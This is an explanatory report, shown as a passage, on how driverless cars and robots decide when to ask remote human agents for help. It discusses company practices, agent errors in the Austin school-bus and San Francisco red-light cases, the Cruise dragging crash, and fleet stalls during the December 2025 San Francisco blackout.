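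The learned policy cut the average number of alerts per session from 17.0 to 10.7, and the share of alerts that led to useful human help rose from 47% to 63%. The area the robot explored rose from 596 to 678 square metres, compared with 569 without alerts.

The experiment measured progress rather than accidents avoided. A robot that fails to ask for help usually stays stuck, while a car may hit something. In training, the policy lost one point for an unnecessary alert, the same as for a moment without progress, and there was no separate penalty for damage. Training a car with such a score would do little to teach it to ask about a rare danger while it was still making good progress.

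In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) taught a simulated robot arm when to ask GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, for help. They restarted the arm repeatedly from the same saved situations and recorded how often it failed without help. This measures something close to p instead of relying on the software's confidence. For a car, engineers would have to do this in simulation, which includes only the hazards they have thought of.

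The arm failed 9 of 200 attempts on its own and 5 of 200 with help available, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It asked for help in 61 attempts, or about 15 for each failure avoided. In 48 of those, Astra handed control back without doing anything. On one set of easy tasks, the arm asked in 19 of 50 attempts, although it had succeeded in all 50 without help. Asking this often did have a benefit, because the arm succeeded in all 139 attempts in which it did not ask.

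*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car, tested in a driving simulator, that asks an AI model in the cloud for help only when the answer is likely to improve its plan. The car generates several possible versions of an unclear scene and works out the best movement in each. It has no reason to ask about an unidentified object on the verge, for example, if the object doesn't affect its plan.

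Suppose an object in the lane is equally likely to be a bag, which the car can drive over without penalty, or a block, which it must steer round at a penalty of 10 points. Without a human's answer, the car has to steer round the object every time and take the 10-point penalty. A correct answer reduces the average penalty to 5 points, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for the delay is less than 5 points.

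Compared with asking at fixed intervals, this method halved unnecessary requests and raised the success rate by more than 6%. However, the car can generate only versions of the scene that its perception software rates as plausible. If none of them contains a ladder, asking about the ladder appears to have no value.

When a hazard is too close for a human to help, the car can hand over to other software on board. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles running red lights. A monitor checked the path chosen by a neural network and switched to a rule-based planner when the path looked too risky. This reduced collisions by 89% compared with the neural network alone. The simulator gave the system some perfect information, including the speed of other vehicles, so the system would probably do less well on a real road.

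In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car asked for advice when it was uncertain and achieved 5–7% higher success, but the advice came during training. The planner in *SafePath* (2025) can delegate decisions to a human, but its main result, a collision rate of 0.13%, comes from a test without delegation. None of these experiments had a person answer requests from a driverless car on a real road.

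### Why fewer requests can look like progress

Requests cost money because a company has to pay people to be available to answer them. One expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* said that remote operation is profitable only if operators do other tasks while they wait, such as monitoring the fleet. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week, which is roughly one hour of an agent's time for every 340 miles. If its cars asked half as often, the same staff could cover about twice the distance.

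Companies also cite a drop in requests as evidence that their software has improved. In its letter, Waymo attributes a fall in requests per mile to improvements in its automated driving system and expects the fall to continue. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional's percentages are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the number of requests fell.

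Motional also uses agents' answers to reduce future requests. When an agent draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it successfully, the company can train its software on the result. A drop in requests for this reason is good, provided the software also learns which obstacles it should still ask about.

A fall in requests can also make a fleet more dangerous. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 requests a month, and two of them concern dangers that would each cause $50,000 of harm. Better perception could eliminate 5,000 needless requests. A higher threshold for asking could also eliminate 5,000, including one of the two that mattered. Either change would leave 5,000 requests a month and, at $5 per request, save $25,000. But the higher threshold would also give up a 90% chance of preventing $50,000 of harm, worth $45,000 on average.

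Koopman argues that measuring how often cars ask for help is counterproductive if it creates pressure to ask less often. He also says companies have a reason not to cut human involvement too far, since a high-profile crash could put them out of business. But a crash may come long after a company has saved the money.

Public criticism can add to the pressure on companies to have their cars ask for help less often. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Koopman recalls that people treated Cruise's frequent use of remote staff as a scandal, and he thinks they were wrong. All seven companies refuse to publish their request rates, and Waymo says the raw number doesn't matter for understanding how its system performs. That is fair if its cars often ask when they could safely proceed, but it also weakens Waymo's claim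 that its falling rate shows improvement.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, defines an intervention rate as the average share of time steps in which a robot stops or asks for help. It warns that this rate depends heavily on the threshold and the software's calibration, and recommends publishing details of the detector with the rate. A company could also have reviewers examine a random sample of drives without requests and count how often the car should have asked for help.

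### The case against asking too often

Companies have reasons besides staff costs for limiting requests. Obinna Asinugo, a product manager at Motional, said in the company's article that passengers may accept occasional help but not interruptions of several minutes. Motional aims to answer requests within seconds, ideally without the passenger noticing. It worries that after a sudden, unexplained stop, a passenger may choose a human driver next time. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure is right, excessive caution could lead to more injuries overall by making passengers choose human drivers.

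Stopped cars also inconvenience people who never chose to ride in them. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable a car's self-driving system. Tesla says it lets its staff drive cars remotely at low speed partly so that they can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder. Koopman, who wants cars to ask for help whenever it would reduce risk, accepts that a surge of requests could leave hundreds of cars blocking the roads during an emergency.

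D should include these costs, but a company may count only its own. Suppose a request costs $5 in staff and passenger time, and the stopped car also delays 40 other people by a minute each. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs them about $13 in total. That raises D from $5 to about $18 and the threshold from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2,500. If the car is blocking a fire engine, the cost could be far higher.

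The industry's argument therefore justifies fewer requests about slight risks, especially on busy roads, but not driving over the ladder, where the 1 in 100 chance of harm is still 25 times the higher threshold. Detecting a hazard early can also make asking less disruptive. A car travelling at 40 mph that detects a possible lane closure 200 m ahead has about 11 seconds before it gets there, and longer if it slows down. If an answer arrives in that time, the car may not have to stop.

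## What the remote human is asked, and how the answer goes wrong

A car can detect a hazard, stop for it and ask for help in time, yet still drive into danger because the human gives the wrong answer. The rule for when to ask included this risk as e, the chance that a human wrongly clears the car to proceed. That chance depends on what the human can see, how the question is worded and how much time the human has to answer. Whether a wrong answer does any harm depends on how well the ADS checks it.

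### From the car's message to the agent's reply

A Waymo car's request goes to a pool of available agents. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the system matches the request with an agent who has passed a certification test for that type of question. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras, replies and returns to the pool. The agent's next request may come from a car in another city.

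Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they join each scene partway through. Someone in the car might have watched a school bus slow down, switch on its lights and open its door, while the agent may see only a yellow vehicle standing at the side of the road. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that remote staff know less about a situation than someone in the vehicle would, and may not have time to catch up. He gives reasons but no measurements.

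Other companies give their agents different information. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the ADS detects, and can see its planned next move. A Motional car sends its agents a description of the situation and a proposed plan, but they have no access to the cameras or microphones in the cabin.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he does not know what a Waymo car does while it waits for the reply. It may drive on slowly, pull over or stand still. Once the reply arrives, the automated driving system (ADS) decides whether to use it.

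### What agents may do at each company

In their letters to the senator, the seven companies describe jobs that range from answering a question to steering the car.

| Company | What agents may do | Where they work | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's own | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes |
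| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | About 9 hours |
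| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | Not given |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and only if the ADS grants access. The system also checks the connection quality before it accepts a command.

The 10 mph limit greatly shortens the distance the car travels before a remote driver can stop it. Tesla has not published its delays, so suppose the video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the brake command takes another 250 milliseconds to return. At 10 mph, the car would travel 6.7 m before braking begins and 2.5 m more while braking at 4 m/s², or about 9 m in total. At 40 mph, it would travel about 67 m.

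Waymo has a more restricted tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move from the outside lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training.

Agents who cannot steer may still make serious decisions about where a car goes. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child had already walked to the kerb, so nobody was under the car, but Koopman counts deciding whether to move a car after such a collision as driving.

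The rules for remote agents also vary by company. Tesla's operators must have held an American driving licence for at least three years. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises this because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo requires all its agents to pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, and retrains them every six months. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. These precautions may well reduce mistakes, but none of the seven companies has published how often its agents give a wrong answer.

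### Why latency matters less when the car has stopped

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent, excluding the time the agent spends looking and thinking. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the one-way figures below. The last column shows how far a car would travel at 40 mph during its longest listed delay.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case | Distance at 40 mph |
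|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Not published | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not published | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 8.9 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published | 5.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 3.6 m |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | 6.0 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's staff cite a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. They add that no research or federal standard has set a similar limit for remote assistance.

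A remote driver steers by watching the effect of each correction. With a delay, the driver sees where the car was a moment ago and may correct too late or too much. A remote assistant does not steer and so avoids this problem. If the car has stopped, a picture that is 250 milliseconds old still shows the car, the kerb and any debris in the right places. Only moving things will be out of place. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second, for instance, will be 1.25 metres further on.

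For a stopped car, the agent's thinking time matters much more than latency. If the agent takes eight seconds to reply and the signal takes a quarter of a second in each direction, latency is about 6% of the delay. In those eight and a half seconds, the cyclist rides more than 40 m, and a bus driver could switch on the red lights. An answer about a changing scene therefore needs an expiry time, after which the ADS discards it and asks again. May Mobility wrote that its system blocks expired commands, but did not say how long a command stays valid.

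### Austin, January 12, 2026

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the left-hand eastbound lane of the undivided road.

The NTSB has published a preliminary account, based partly on video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, heading east, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

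The car behaved more cautiously than the human drivers around it until the agent answered. It detected the bus, stopped, and then asked for help. The failure occurred when the agent gave a wrong answer and the ADS accepted it.

The NTSB's account, released on March 3, 2026, does not explain why the agent said "No", and the agency had published no later findings by early September. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether high latency had made the agent's information out of date. Neither is a likely explanation, because Novi is in the United States, where Waymo's typical latency is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out before and after the reply.

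The agent's view is a more promising line of inquiry. Three cars drove through the lane between the Waymo car and the bus, and any of them could have briefly hidden the stop arms. If the video was dark or heavily compressed, the flashing lights may have been hard to see. The agent could also have taken the steady traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, since drivers are supposed to stop when it is. A recording of the agent's screen would help show what the agent saw. May Mobility records its agents' screens, while Waymo says only that it logs every interaction.

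It is also unclear why the car sent the question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles prompted it. The NTSB's account mentions the first three cars before the question but does not link the two. If the passing vehicles did prompt the question, the ADS may have treated other drivers' illegal passing as evidence that the bus's signals were off. The agent, watching the same traffic, could then have made the same mistake.

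Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote agents' location, latency and qualifications, and for reporting. Based on what the NTSB has published so far, the rules on location and latency would probably not have prevented the Austin error.

### One question about two facts

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "No" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one but its signals are off. The ADS cannot determine which, so it cannot compare the answer with its own data. If its cameras had already identified a school bus with high confidence, a separate answer from the agent that the vehicle was some other kind of bus would have revealed a misunderstanding that a single "No" could hide.

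The car could have asked two separate questions, such as "What kind of vehicle is this?" and "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?" The second question should allow the answer "I can't tell". Without that option, an agent whose view is blocked must answer "Yes" or "No", and that answer determines whether the car moves. The NTSB does not say which replies the agent's screen offered.

The agent was also asked only for a fact, although the answer worked as permission to drive. An agent who thinks of the task as labelling a picture may take less care than one who sees "If you answer No, the car will pass this bus". But agents who see the consequence may answer "Yes" whenever they are in doubt, which would leave the car waiting behind parked buses. That error delays traffic, whereas a wrong "No" can send a car past children crossing the road.

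### Automation bias and the usual answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It is a particular risk when the car proposes a plan and the agent only has to approve it, as can happen at Motional and May Mobility. Approving a plan takes less effort than drawing a different path, and an agent who has approved many good plans may stop checking for mistakes.

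Automation bias explains the Austin answer less well, because the question, as the NTSB quotes it, did not suggest a reply. The car had also stopped, a hint that the signals might be on, and the agent's answer contradicted that hint.

The agent may instead have expected the usual answer. Suppose the bus's signals are off in 95 of every 100 requests like this one. An agent who always answers "No" without looking is right 95% of the time but misses every bus whose signals are on. Waymo measures its agents' performance by correctness and handling time, and this agent would do well on both. To find such a problem, a company has to measure how often agents answer "No" when the signals are on.

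Measuring handling time can also pressure agents to answer before they understand the scene. Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect to a car and resolve its request. Koopman gives a hypothetical example of a tired agent who, with a timer counting down to a reprimand, mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and presses "proceed". Companies may still have good reasons to measure time, since a slow reply can leave a car blocking the road. Speed and care conflict most in the rare cases where a careful look takes longer than usual.

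### How long a person needs to understand the scene

The companies' published figures do not show how quickly an agent can give a reliable answer. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" includes easy questions and wrong answers. Koopman's estimate of 45 seconds to a minute for a confusing scene is for a person who has to take over the driving. A narrow question about a bus's lights should take less time.

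Researchers could measure this directly by showing trained agents recordings of scenes where the right answer is known, and varying the time allowed, the wording of the question and the length of the earlier video. They would record response times and the share of wrong answers for each version. Waymo already trains its agents with recordings of real events and tests them before certification, so it has much of the material needed.

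Such a test would need many scenes. If agents made no errors on 300 buses with active signals, their true rate of wrong "No" answers could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such scenes without an error. The company would also have to mix these scenes into ordinary work without telling the agents, because agents who know they are being tested will look more carefully than agents who expect another parked bus.

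### How much one "No" should count

An ADS does not have to treat an answer as certain. It can combine the answer with its own estimate, using Bayes' rule:

P(active | "No") = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Here p is the car's estimate, before the agent answers, of the probability that the signals are active. The agent says "No" with probability m when the signals are active and c when they are off. Suppose m is 2% and c is 98%, so the agent is right 98% of the time in both cases. The table shows the probability that the signals are active after one "No", and after a second "No" from another agent whose errors are independent of the first agent's.

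| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |

If the car was 90% sure that the signals were active, a single "No" from a good agent still leaves about a one in six chance that they are, so the car should stay put and look again. If the car's estimate was only 10%, a "No" leaves a chance of about one in 440, and driving on is easier to defend.

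The NTSB has not published the car's estimate, and we can't infer it from the fact that the car stopped, because stopping for a possible school bus is sensible even if the chance is only 10%. A high estimate would mean that the ADS gave the agent's answer too much weight, while a low one would point to an earlier weakness in perception, since the bus had flashing lights and two stop arms out in clear daylight.

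A second agent would add some cost, but only for answers that would set a car moving past a possible danger. If both agents look at the same few seconds of video while a passing car hides the stop arms, however, both are likely to be wrong, so the second agent should look a few seconds later or use another camera. The ADS can make a similar check itself by waiting until its cameras have had a clear view of the bus for several seconds without detecting red lights or a stop arm.

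### The San Francisco red light, January 2024

Two years before the Austin incident, a Waymo car waiting at a red light in San Francisco moved off before the light changed. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped crossing from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Waymo gave this account in its crash report to NHTSA (2024), which it filed because a passenger in its car said the moped might have been damaged. The report lists no injuries.

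In the report's narrative, Waymo does not explain why the car moved off or mention a remote agent. Koopman blames a remote assistant's mistake, citing a Forbes article. The report gives the car's speed as 0 mph and its movement as "stopped", which was true by the time the rider fell. Anyone sorting crash reports by those two entries would find a stationary car and a fallen moped, and could miss the red light.

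Neither Koopman nor Waymo gives the wording of the car's question, so it is unclear whether it was as ambiguous as the one in Austin. In both cases, a stopped car was safe until a human answered, and the answer concerned a signal for traffic to stop. Such a signal does not block the road, so a car that checks only for obstacles will find a clear path through a red light or past a school bus.

### Whether the ADS rejects unsafe advice

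The seven companies' promises that their cars will ignore unsafe advice differ in scope. Waymo says in its letter that the ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions", and that it tests this in every software release. Motional says, as an example, that its car would not proceed if there were an object in the planned path. Zoox goes further, saying its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

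The companies' promises are most credible when the danger is an object the car can detect. Waymo mentions a video in which one of its cars waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The San Francisco car also braked for the moped after the agent's mistake, so the ADS's collision avoidance was still working. But the car braked only after entering the junction, and the rider fell anyway.

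As with the ladder, the protection is weaker when the agent supplies a fact that the ADS cannot establish with confidence. The "No" in Austin was an answer to a question, not a path suggestion, so the error does not strictly contradict Waymo's narrower promise, but it does contradict the general assurance that Waymo's ADS would ignore dangerous advice.

The Austin case therefore justifies the doubts that Senator Edward J. Markey's office has about Waymo's system, but it is weaker evidence about the other six companies because both known cases involve Waymo cars. Motional says none of its agents has contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility declined to say whether any of theirs had, saying the information is confidential. The two known cases are also not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many answers its agents give or how many bad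 ones its cars have refused.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats the company's position that the ADS decides whether to use advice. If so, the ADS shares the blame when it accepts a bad answer. Koopman draws the same conclusion and wants the law to hold the manufacturer responsible. He warns against blaming the agent instead, who may be poorly placed to see the danger and is easy to replace.

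How a company responds to errors can have a similar effect. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. That is useful if the agent was careless, but if the question was ambiguous or a passing car hid the stop arms, the next agent is likely to make the same mistake. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result, which could correct a badly worded question.

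Waymo responded publicly to the NTSB's account by saying it appreciates the agency's work. In November 2026, when regulators began reviewing its earlier school bus recall, the company said it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It has not said whether those improvements include a clearer question, a better view for the agent or a second check before a car acts on a "No".

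## What the car does when help is late or missing

If a remote human's answer arrives too late or not at all, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is the stable, stopped state that Level 4 requires, and engineers call the movement that takes the car there a minimal risk manoeuvre. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco began such a manoeuvre before any human had looked at the scene, and dragged a woman along the road. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions in the same city because they waited for a human.

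### Stopping in the lane, pulling over or leaving the road

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line. This is type 1 in ISO's standard *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024). In type 2, the in-lane stop, the car follows its lane while it brakes. On a bend, a straight stop can carry the car into the next lane, but a car whose steering has failed may have no alternative.

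*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) divides the places where a car can end up into two broad categories. In "stop-in-path", the car stops in its lane. In "park vehicle", it leaves the lane and parks, which requires working steering, brakes and propulsion, and software that can still detect other road users. A car therefore usually needs more of its abilities to reach a safer stopping place, even though it may have just lost some of them.

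SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify which stops are good enough. Bryant Walker Smith (2022), writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, recalled once proposing a hierarchy of stopping places that ran from stopping on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders and car parks, to the front of a hospital emergency department. The hospital would be the right place if a passenger had collapsed, but not if a brake were failing.

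How a car should stop depends on its surroundings and the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder and slows gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar stops immediately. The shuttle can no longer check the road ahead reliably, and a sudden stop at low speed endangers few people.

Depending on the scene, waiting for help can be better than pulling over at once. In an example with invented figures, a car on a 25 mph street has struck something it cannot identify, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person is underneath. If moving would add $1 million of injury, pulling over at once costs $10,000 on average. Waiting a minute for a human to look might carry a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $20,000 rear-end crash, for an average cost of $10.

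On a freeway, a car that has lost one sensor without hitting anything has almost no chance of dragging someone, but staying in a live lane for a minute might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 million crash, an expected cost of $2,000. The car on the freeway should therefore get off the road, unlike the car on the street, which should stay where it is.

Several companies told Senator Markey that their cars typically pull over if they lose their connection. Interiano wrote that Aurora's lorries also make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to their requests for help. Waymo's cars, by contrast, stayed stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights while they waited for responses.

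### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their traffic light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

Cruise later commissioned a legal review from Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from both reviews. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

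| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | It hits her | 18.6 mph |
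| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and sound | Moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes it begin a gradual stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 mph |

Smart Cities Dive gives the same impact speed, top speed and dragging distance, but its figures also come from the commissioned report, so they are not independent confirmation. According to the timeline, the car covered 20 feet in the seven seconds between the restart and the final stop, an average of about 2 mph. The 7.7 mph must have been a brief peak, though Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* presents it as the speed of the whole movement.

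Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. The figures support this, because ordinary tyres on a dry road can manage the deceleration needed to stop from 18.4 mph in 6.6 m. That deceleration is about 5 m/s², or about 7 m/s² if the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond.

### How the Cruise car misread the impact

The robotaxi had hit the woman with its front bumper, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying where it was, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, and moved the trapped woman in an unnecessary attempt to leave that lane.

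Both the classification and the failure to notice the woman afterwards began when the software lost track of her. It had followed her steadily until the Nissan hit her, then recognised her only intermittently. Just before the robotaxi hit her, its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. A camera on its left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither identified nor tracked them.

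The robotaxi eventually stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement. One front wheel spun, and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car's ability to move accurately. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

No human could have prevented the Cruise robotaxi from moving again, because it restarted only 0.05 seconds after stopping. By comparison, a message takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's American agents. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected quickly, and their slightly delayed video showed the woman on the bonnet, but the robotaxi was already pulling over.

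The dragging began with a missed detection, because the software did not represent a person under the car. But the robotaxi still had reason to wait. It had braked for an object in the road ahead, which its software treated as a possible vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, and then hit it. A system that has just hit what may be a person should get a human's view before it moves. The robotaxi contacted Arizona but moved without waiting for an answer, so this was also a missed request for help.

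Exponent attributed the collision to the Nissan's driver, who had knocked the woman into the robotaxi's path and then fled. This does not explain why the robotaxi then drove on. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and investigated before moving.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified even if it blocked the road, and he suggests keeping a safety driver on board while the technology is still developing. He suspects that criticism of stranded Cruise cars encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly, but he has no design document to support this. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, this was partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging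 at a meeting the day after the crash.

### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, because a light that seems dark could be a working red light that the cameras missed.

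Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these confirmations as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, Waymo (2026) wrote that its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. The filing mentions no time limit after which a car would stop waiting and do something else.

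The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., replies slowed, and cars stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first failures. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets shortly before 5 p.m. in San Francisco at that time of year and an unlit signal is harder to see in the dark. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. This could have delayed both requests and replies, though Waymo's filing does not mention the networks.

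Smith noted for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to go when it cannot move because another Waymo is waiting in front. To break up the jam, someone has to work out which car must leave first. Smith doubts this is easy for a system that treats each car separately.

### Counting the stranded cars

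Waymo initially claimed that its data on stopped cars was confidential, then released a figure on January 30, 2026. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops in the affected area that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The average was 1.9 stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) were therefore wrong to report these stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped.

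More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64, someone had to fetch the car, which fits the counts of 62 in KQED and at least 63 in SFCTA. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo says that not every stop involved a dark signal. The count could include a car stuck behind a broken-down van, for example, and the company says that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help. This is a good reason not to treat 1,593, the count of long stops, as the number of failed crossings. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one of them, most crossings would have involved no long wait.

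These averages don't show how much harm a single car can do. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Video played at a city hearing in March 2026 showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed, according to Axios (2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*).

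### How a surge of requests stops a fleet

A company can have enough agents on most days and far too few during a blackout. Suppose it runs 800 cars and has 40 agents on duty. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent two minutes. That adds up to 1,600 minutes of work an hour, which occupies about 27 of the 40 agents.

The 13 spare agents are a comfortable margin as long as the cars get into difficulty independently, because the number of busy agents would then vary randomly by about √27, or roughly five in either direction. In a power cut, the problems are no longer independent, since hundreds of cars have the same one at once.

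If 800 cars each make ten requests an hour, 8,000 requests arrive every hour. Forty agents who can each answer 30 an hour can handle 1,200, so the backlog grows by 6,800 an hour. The company would need 267 agents to keep up.

This assumes that the cars keep sending new requests while they wait. If they stand still instead, the queue stops growing, but only because most of the fleet has stopped. At ten requests an hour, a car drives for six minutes between requests. The agents answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving, two with an agent and 32 waiting. At any moment, 120 cars are moving, 40 are receiving help and 640 are waiting in the queue. The fleet would get most of the way to this state in about 15 minutes.

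Shortening each exchange helps as much as adding staff. If an agent could confirm a dark signal in ten seconds, the same 40 agents could answer 14,400 requests an hour, enough to handle 8,000. An agent who has to study traffic from several directions may need much longer.

Waymo reports fewer agents per car than the example has. The roughly 70 agents in its February 2026 letter serve more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 20 in the example. Waymo says the 70 include its Event Response Team, which handles collisions and dealings with the police.

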